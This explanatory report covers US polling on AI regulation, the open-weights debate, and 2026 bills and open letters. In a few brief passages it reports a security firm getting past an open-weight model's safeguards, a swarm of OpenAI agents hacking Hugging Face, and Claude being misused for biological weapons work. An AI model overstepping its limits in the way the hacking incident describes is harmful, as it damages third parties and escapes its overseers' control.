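# Public demand for AI regulation and the case for openness and transparency

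## What regulation, openness and transparency mean in this dispute

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models. What the law should require before a company releases one, and whether anyone should be able to download it, have become political questions. In October 2026 two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months earlier a coalition of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. More than 270 companies and organisations have signed it, by Microsoft's count.

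Taken literally, the demand for AI regulation is compatible with the demand for openness and transparency. A law could require every model to pass a safety test and still let companies publish the ones that pass. Much of the dispute arises because people on both sides use "regulation", "openness" and "transparency" to mean several different things.

### Weights, and who holds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by using software to adjust billions of numbers repeatedly until the model produces useful output. These numbers, called weights, together determine how the model behaves. The weights are the most expensive part of the model to produce, but anyone who has a copy of them and hardware strong enough to run it has a working model.

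With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through a service that the developer or a licensed host runs. The developer can therefore watch for misuse and cut off users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, found people using it in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned their accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from using a model for harm.

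An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Modifying usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on new data and costs very little compared with the original training. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines or recall the copies, as the signatories of the July letter concede. A licence can forbid certain uses but is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it.

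"Open source" is, or should be, a stricter term than "open weights". An open-source model comes with its weights, its training code, and its training data or a full account of them. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch or find out exactly what went into it from the weights alone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes the same distinction in a draft statute, in which an open-weights release makes the parameters available and an open-source release adds the code and the training data under a recognised licence. Everyday usage is looser. CBS News calls a model open source when its source code is public, without mentioning data, and Özcan and colleagues complain that many releases sold as "open" leave out the data or the full code.

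### Three things that "openness" can mean

A developer can publish a model's weights. It can also disclose what the model can do, how it tested the model and what went wrong, or share research methods and results that other people can check and build on. Advocates often ask for all three together, but a company can do any of them without the others.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a closed model, along with a long system card describing the model's risks and the tests behind the release. Meta did nearly the reverse in 2025, when it released the weights of its most advanced models but, as Özcan and colleagues note, published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, had published a framework for moderating user inputs that included no testing of dangerous capabilities.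 Research can also come from outside the developer. When the security firm Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, one of its researchers described the episode in a blog post. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and had not heard back.

Weights and documents also give outsiders different information. With the weights, an outsider can run experiments that the developer never thought of, or never wanted, without permission. But the weights don't show which tests the developer ran before release or what it decided to overlook. A safety report may contain that record, though the reader has to take the developer's word for it. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify that a company follows its published framework, or that the framework works.

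### From promises to prohibition

"Regulation" stretches at least as far. The options run from light to heavy roughly as follows.

| Option | What the developer must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing by law; the company makes its own promises | Ask, and criticise |
| Mandatory disclosure | Publish or report specified facts about models, tests and failures | Penalise silence and false reports |
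| Mandatory testing | Put the model through a check before release | See the results and, in some proposals, block the release |
| Licensing | Obtain approval for the model, or for the company itself | Refuse or withdraw approval |
| Pause or ban | Stop training or releasing models above some level | Enforce the stop |

Most existing practice is voluntary. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found only a few jurisdictions starting to make such practices legal duties. One is California, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States*, an overview of the new rules for AI developers. He finds mainly voluntary arrangements at the federal level, including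 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Mandatory testing need not give the government power to block a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

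Other proposals would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such federal bills. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards. The MONITOR Act would go on to full licensing, with approval for each model before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

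Licensing can also apply to the company. Under a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's consent to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A "kill switch" law, another popular idea, is harder to place on the scale because it takes effect after a system is released. The bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Department order a system to be slowed or shut down. At the far end of the scale, lawmakers have suggested banning superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

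The same legal duty can affect closed and open-weight models very differently. A safety report takes about as much work for either. But if a law requires developers to be able to shut down their models, a company that has published the weights cannot comply unless the law covers only the copies it controls. Such a law can therefore prevent developers from publishing weights even if it never mentions them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required shutdown capabilities along with safety protocols and outside audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models takes into account that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. It steers them towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people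 who build on the model, as Özcan and colleagues describe.

### Disclosure by law

The two camps' terms overlap on mandatory disclosure. In a commentary on draft federal legislation, the think tank LawAI explains that "transparency" there means requiring each frontier company to publish a safety framework, which describes how it evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks, and a model card with the release of a particular model. This requirement is also regulation, because a company that did not publish these documents would break the law.

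The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The report would cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, though companies could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The bill would also license the independent bodies that verify developers' work, but not the models themselves.

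A binding rule is any legal duty on developers that carries a penalty for breach. This includes a duty to publish, which is different from a duty to be safe. A company could release a dangerous model and still comply with a pure disclosure law, as long as it described the model honestly. Much of the disagreement between the camps depends on whether publicity alone would stop a company from doing that, which is an empirical question.

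### From 2023 to 2026

Open letters published in 2023 were early statements of both positions. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, signed the letter. The request was narrower than its reputation, because the institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or take existing systems off the market.

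Advocates of openness replied later that year in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

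The signatories used "openness" broadly. They asked for a spectrum of approaches "from open source to open science", wanted regulators to have better tools for monitoring large AI systems, and said they disagreed about how to release open-source AI. Signing did not commit anyone to publishing the weights of every model. In March 2024, while the US Commerce Department was gathering comments on open models, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of model weights.

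Governments had meanwhile moved towards regulating AI, though the US government then moved away from it. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, and world governments held a summit on AI safety. The US federal government later came to fear overregulation and worked against states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By the end of 2026, pressure had shifted back towards regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

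China had also changed the argument about weights. Chinese companies were giving away strong models that American firms found cheap and useful. The chairmen of two House committees responded by urging a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, while Congress worked on a bill to promote American open-source models, as reported in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The case for openness became partly about national interest. The 2023 statement was mostly about research, scrutiny and accountability. The company letter of 2026 repeats some of that but emphasises cost, competition and American leadership.

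### Who stands where

The July letter did not divide the industry into two clear camps. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) discusses it alongside two other statements from the same week. OpenAI, which had previously advocated licensing, added its name to the July letter after publication. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The two positions are compatible, because the July letter concerns who may have a model's weights and *Pacing the Frontier* concerns how fast the most advanced work should go.

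At the end of 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who drafted the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wanted the government to have the power to refuse a model's release. Representative-elect William Lawrence had called for a complete pause on AI development. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, wanted lawmakers to leave open weights alone. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar plea in December (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

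Anthropic keeps its weights closed and did not sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He maintains that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. Mozilla signed the letter and also supports regulation. It has written that "binding rules should be a part" of the response to AI, and Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* asks for enforceable regulation and rejects self-regulation. Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would have developers open a model's weights only once they have credible evidence that they can keep its risks under control.

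## What opinion polls find

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI. In many telephone and online polls in 2026, majorities in both parties supported more regulation. The polls show much less clearly which rules people want, and hardly any included a question about who should be able to download a model.

### The majority for more regulation

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". When the centre questioned mostly the same people again in June and July, 68% answered "too little", according to the tables in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but sampling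 error alone could explain the increase.

Public demand for regulation predates the year's security incidents. Nearly two-thirds of the public already thought the government was doing too little months before July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face. The demand also comes from people who like the technology. In the spring, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country answered "too little", as did 63% of the heaviest users in the summer.

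Other pollsters get similar results when they offer respondents a real alternative. Navigator Research's October figure was also two-thirds. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten of the 1,000 likely Georgia voters interviewed by telephone thought the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves. Support is higher among Democrats than Republicans, at 82% to 61% in Georgia and 80% to 58% in Annenberg's summer survey. The figures for independents are less reliable. Annenberg's press release reported that 72% of them answered "too little" in the spring, but its later tables give 61%, from a group of only 162 people.

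Much larger majorities usually come from questions that are easier to agree with. In April, 91% of 2,840 voters supported some level of government regulation of AI, according to Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), but that includes people who want very little. Only 57% supported "significant" regulation, which is still more than the share who wanted it for airlines (47%) or social media (28%), though less than for pharmaceuticals (61%).

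The quality of the samples varies too. Some pollsters use probability-based panels, which recruit people at random instead of taking volunteers. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a larger survey, of 5,154 adults, that used a non-probability sample from a market research company. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, region and other traits. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology. But the majority was about two-thirds in both a telephone poll in one state and a national online panel, so the recruitment method probably doesn't explain it. All these surveys are American, so they can't show what people in Britain or the European Union want.

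### Slower, but not stopped

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share was almost the same in February, when 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also accepted "not sure", which 16% chose, so the comparison could miss a small shift. In early May, YouGov (2026) found a higher share, 71%, saying AI was advancing too fast.

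About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That goal is hard to disagree with, and people can agree with it without supporting any particular law. Supporters of licensing and supporters of open weights could both give this answer.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September poll of 1,202 adults in which 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question did not specify who would write the standards or what would happen to a model that failed them.

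Quinnipiac then offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) combines the first two groups and reports nearly eight in ten for "slowing or stopping", though most of them chose slowing.

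Support for a pause looks much larger when a survey asks about it separately. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured immediately halting the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. Its survey was a year older and asked about more advanced systems, so wording can't explain the whole gap. Still, many people who approve of a pause would probably choose a slowdown if offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference among 2,051 adults surveyed by YouGov in mid-September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common answer was to slow it down.

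### What the same people also want

CBS found that competition with China was one reason for not stopping AI development. Most respondents thought that the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, while 81% thought that safety should come before innovation. Claims Journal points out that these answers don't show which goal people would give up first.

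AP-NORC's respondents rated several government priorities separately, so the results suggest only a rough order. Some 81% thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, but only 45% said the same about competing with China, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*. About half considered promoting innovation highly important. Republicans cared more than Democrats about China and economic growth, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

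A few pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed in AI development. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. That result partly reflects the appeal of the word "careful". *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in a Change Research survey of 2,702 voters in April, a majority still preferred stricter regulation when the question suggested that the US might lose its lead. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% would rather go as fast as possible. In the same poll, 79% wanted the US to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans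 Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

People also hope for benefits, mainly in medicine. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. Privacy came last, with 6% expecting a positive effect and 69% a negative one. Although many people want to stay ahead of China, only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with it.

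People view AI's effect on society more negatively than its effect on themselves. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% thought it good for them personally and 49% bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A person can consistently find a chatbot useful at work and want the government to restrain its maker. But their support for a rule might depend on whether it made the chatbot worse or more expensive, which none of these questions mentioned.

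### Whom people trust

About three-quarters of Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% did not have much, and 3% had a lot. The distrust extends to rules the industry writes for itself. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, 43% thought companies had designed their regulatory proposals mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public.

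Supporters of binding rules can cite that finding as a reason not to rely on companies' promises. On the other side of the dispute, advocates of open weights can cite it as a warning about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they regulate, for instance by keeping out smaller competitors.

The public doesn't have much more confidence in politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. TRT Haber reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Annenberg found some evidence that people's views on AI did not yet follow party loyalties. It asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, and AI regulation drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24%.

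*National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), from the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, asked 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. 55% answered "not a lot" or "not at all", and 36% answered a great deal or a fair amount. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found 74% of voters in favour of regulation by a bipartisan government agency, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Distrust of the current government is therefore compatible with wanting government to act, though the word "bipartisan" may have reassured people who dislike whichever party is in power.

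Answers about who should oversee AI vary greatly with how the question is asked. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a May survey of 1,002 registered voters, let respondents assign responsibility to several institutions, while other polls made respondents choose between institutions.

| Poll | What it asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
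| Verasight, April 2026 | Who should be responsible for AI safety | Companies 43%, government 28%, independent third party 26% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |

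The same firm ran both surveys, but an opponent of regulation could cite the April result and a supporter the June one. The results can be reconciled because many people seem to want companies to be responsible for safety without having the authority to decide what is safe enough. Most people already view cars this way, holding a carmaker responsible for its brakes while expecting the government to decide whether the brakes are good enough. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that regulation had "got to be dual".

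Polls also seem to conflict on the roles of the federal government and the states. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation and 15% the states, with 33% unsure. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites polling in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. These questions measure different things, since someone may want national rules but doubt that the present Congress will write good ones. Either result on its own is weak evidence of public opinion on preemption, a federal law that would bar states from making their own rules.

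### Publishing test results, and publishing weights

Disclosure is about as popular as anything pollsters ask about. In Verasight's June survey, 89% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to publish the safety-test results of their most powerful systems, and 11% opposed it. Strong supporters made up 55% of all respondents. Independent review before deployment also had 89% support, and 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk".

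Support falls surprisingly little as the government's power grows, partly because the question about blocking is worded as if someone has already found a risk. In practice, the hard part is deciding how much risk is too much and whose tests to believe. A person could agree with the question and still oppose the threshold in a particular bill.

These results are also open to agreement bias, in which respondents tend to approve of whatever an interviewer proposes, especially on subjects they know little about. Verasight reports only degrees of support and opposition for the disclosure rule, with no undecided group and no mention of cost. In the same survey, a third of people lacked the information to judge the industry's proposals. When asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge the safety of a model over which they disagreed, 56% were not familiar enough with the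 situation to have an opinion. People can reasonably want test results published without having followed that dispute. But the 89% probably includes many people who approved without much thought, and the two-thirds who choose "too little" from a balanced set of answers are a safer measure of demand.

In Gallup's poll, 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test and evaluate an AI system's safety before its release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted the company to do it. Respondents could choose more than one. Independent experts need access to a model to test it. A law could guarantee that access, the developer could grant it, or making the weights public would give it to everyone. Gallup didn't ask which of these people preferred.

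Some polls use "transparent" in another sense, to mean that a business such as a shop or an employer says when it uses AI. RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov’t Aren’t Doing Enough on AI Standards* reports a Quinnipiac finding that 76% of Americans thought businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI. This does not show that they want developers to publish their safety tests, let alone their models' weights.

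There is very little polling on open weights. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that researches public opinion and AI regulation, asked about open-sourcing powerful models in an early survey. Its executive director, Daniel Colson, took the results as a sign of sympathy with "caution and intervention". One early survey by an organisation with a stake in the issue can't establish what the public thinks now, especially since few respondents would have come across the distinction between an open-weight model and an open-source one. Large majorities support regulation and disclosure, but this doesn't show whether most people would restrict or permit downloads of model weights, so neither side has good grounds for claiming that the public supports its position.

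### How much people know and care

Most Americans don't claim to know much about AI. In March 2026, 34% said they knew "just some" about it and 19% "hardly anything" (Quinnipiac University, 2026, trend tables). The shares had barely changed in a year. Using AI more may not help much. Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers concluded from her team's surveys that use seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Poll answers about "independent safety standards" are therefore better read as a wish for someone competent to check AI than as a verdict on a bill.

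Poll results on fear of extinction depend heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

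Jain's survey, from late May and early June, also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Nearly all of the 27% who thought extinction likely ranked other issues higher. Yet in a Fox News poll a couple of weeks earlier, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. People readily call a problem urgent when a pollster raises it, so the 6% figure is more useful to a politician deciding what to spend time on.

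That figure may have gone out of date quickly, because AI mattered to a majority in the November exit poll. But the questions aren't comparable, because the exit poll raised the subject itself and combined AI with data centres, which people experience very differently from a model's safety tests. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, while the share wanting more regulation hardly changed. The Georgia voters who opposed more construction worried mainly about the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity. Some of the new political interest in AI may therefore come from people who have no settled opinion about frontier models. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested such opinions more directly by making voters choose between competing policies for advanced AI.

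## How opinion holds up when surveys present trade-offs and counterarguments

Support for binding rules on AI mostly holds up when survey respondents are given an alternative policy or an argument against regulation, but support for halting AI does not. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, and 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

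That swing is a framing effect, in which people's answers change with how a question presents the choice, even though their views haven't changed. Polls that ask about one policy at a time are vulnerable to it because they don't show what people would give up to get the policy. Fathom's *AI Governance*, an analysis of national polling, criticises standard surveys for finding easy agreement on principles that do little to guide lawmakers. Researchers have tried to make the questions harder by asking people to choose between policies, giving them both sides' arguments first, and randomly varying the features of a proposal.

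### Choosing between two policies

The AI Policy Institute used forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between two stated policies, although it also accepted "not sure". In its central question, respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the standards to a ban, by 66% to 21%. The ban would have lasted only until further research showed that more powerful systems would be safe.

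Support for the ban fell in both parties when standards were added as an option, from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation were therefore probably objecting to the lack of rules. Many of the people who favoured an immediate halt in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey might also have accepted standards, since nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development.

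The same thing happened with data centres. 57% of voters wanted to keep data centres out of their community when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative included guardrails on the AI systems inside. In the regulated case, 47% accepted the data centre. Democrats split evenly on it, at 44% each, while Republicans accepted it by 54% to 29%. The guardrails could include worker retraining as well as safety requirements, so some people may have chosen them for the sake of jobs. They did not cover water or electricity, which may be why more than a third of voters still refused.

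The institute's report describes its central questions as having "the counterargument attached". The wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) supports that description for some questions but not for the one that produced the 78%. The standards option in that question named two dangers that the rules would address, AI-made bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The other option made users responsible for all illegal activity and placed no additional regulation on developers, but it mentioned no benefit of leaving developers alone, such as faster medical research or a stronger position against China. The survey's widest margin between two policies therefore came from one of its least balanced questions.

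The survey tested federal oversight in eight ways, and six of the questions did include an argument against it.

| Oversight option | Alternative | Argument against oversight in the question | Oversight | Alternative or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | Oppose | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
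| More active government review | Focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs | Company testing, with government stepping in after problems | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review by executive order | Oppose | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% |
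| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by government experts | Oppose | Too much influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% |

Respondents favored oversight every time, by at least five to two. The table can't show how much the arguments mattered, because the policies also differ from row to row. Required review got 65% with no counterargument, less than two other kinds of review got with one. But the question just before it included a warning about red tape, so respondents may still have had that objection in mind.

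The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples for several topics, so different respondents saw different versions of a question. But its published results don't list a smaller group for any of these eight questions, so everyone seems to have answered all of them. If so, people who had just approved of government testing may have wanted their next answer to be consistent with that.

The AI Policy Institute also has a stake in the result. It wrote and ran the questionnaire itself, and in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), a release about a different poll, it announced that voters "want lawmakers to act". The respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results were close. This is decent evidence that the institute's panel is no more unusual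 than YouGov's, but not that the wording is fair, since both polls used the same wording.

In an earlier poll, the AI Policy Institute also offered standards as the middle option among four choices, which ranged from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% preferred a system in which a government board had to certify a new model before release. People without firm views often pick a moderate-sounding option, so some of this support may be weak. Still, voters treated certification before release, a strong form of regulation, as the moderate choice.

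A middle option also helps explain why polls conflict on whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 50% of voters would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would bar states from regulating. Many people who want federal leadership evidently don't want to stop states from regulating while they wait for it.

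The most common argument against strict American rules is that China would overtake the United States. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, a majority preferred stricter rules even at that risk. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz, who works for the polling firm, reports a similar majority in its March 2025 survey, which asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Most respondents in that survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. They could answer without believing that stricter rules conflict with keeping the lead, and someone who doubts that safety rules would hand China the lead gives up little by accepting the trade-off.

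### Reading both sides first

People may choose regulation in a poll because they have never heard a good case against it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 that tried to address this problem. The programme, which is part of the University of Maryland, briefed respondents on each proposal and showed them arguments for and against it before asking for their view. Experts from both sides had checked the briefings for accuracy and balance and confirmed that the arguments were the strongest available.

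The proposals concerned AI programs that make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, banking, healthcare and criminal justice. One would require these programs to pass a government test for legal violations, biased decisions and security weaknesses before they could be used.

Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulation convincing. These arguments included the claims that caution would hurt innovation and that private companies could deal with risks faster than the government. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for regulation convincing. For any pair of opposing arguments, the shares add up to at least 136%, so at least 36% of respondents must have found both convincing.

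After reading these arguments, 79% favoured the test, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, and 78% favoured letting the government audit programs already in use and order companies to fix problems. Both figures were within two points of those in a similar survey in March 2024. People can evidently accept that regulation has real drawbacks and still want it, which a question without arguments can't show.

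The Program for Public Consultation did not report results for a comparison group that skipped the arguments, so it is unclear how many people changed their minds because of the briefing. Its surveys on another topic suggest that opinion could shift. Support for an international treaty banning weapons that fire without human control fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, although both surveys used the same kind of briefing.

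Polls from 2023 give a rough idea of how presenting both sides affects support. After an open letter called for a pause in AI development, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause, depending on the wording. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found 51% support. Its question attributed the letter to "some" technology leaders, where one YouGov version had mentioned more than 1,000, and added the view of leaders who disagreed. The opposing view alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because one YouGov version also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% support.

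The Maryland survey is limited because it used opt-in panels and only 7.9% of those invited responded. Its main subject also differed from the one that now divides the two camps. A test for bias in hiring software addresses a harm that people can easily picture, while it is uncertain whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon. The survey shows that support for pre-release testing can withstand good objections, but not that support for testing frontier models would withstand the objections specific to it.

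### Varying the proposal at random

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, a survey experiment that randomly varies several features of a proposal to measure the effect of each. It included 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Unlike the American polls, the experiment provides evidence from Britain and the European Union.

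Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented regulations, three pairs each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and picked the regulation they preferred from each pair. Each regulation aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Software assigned these features at random.

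Lundgren and Tallberg summarise the choices with marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, whatever the other features were. Respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair, so the average over all proposals is 50%. Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%, which is the reported 12-point gap. Both groups of proposals had the same mix of government rules and firms' rules, so a preference for government can't have produced the gap.

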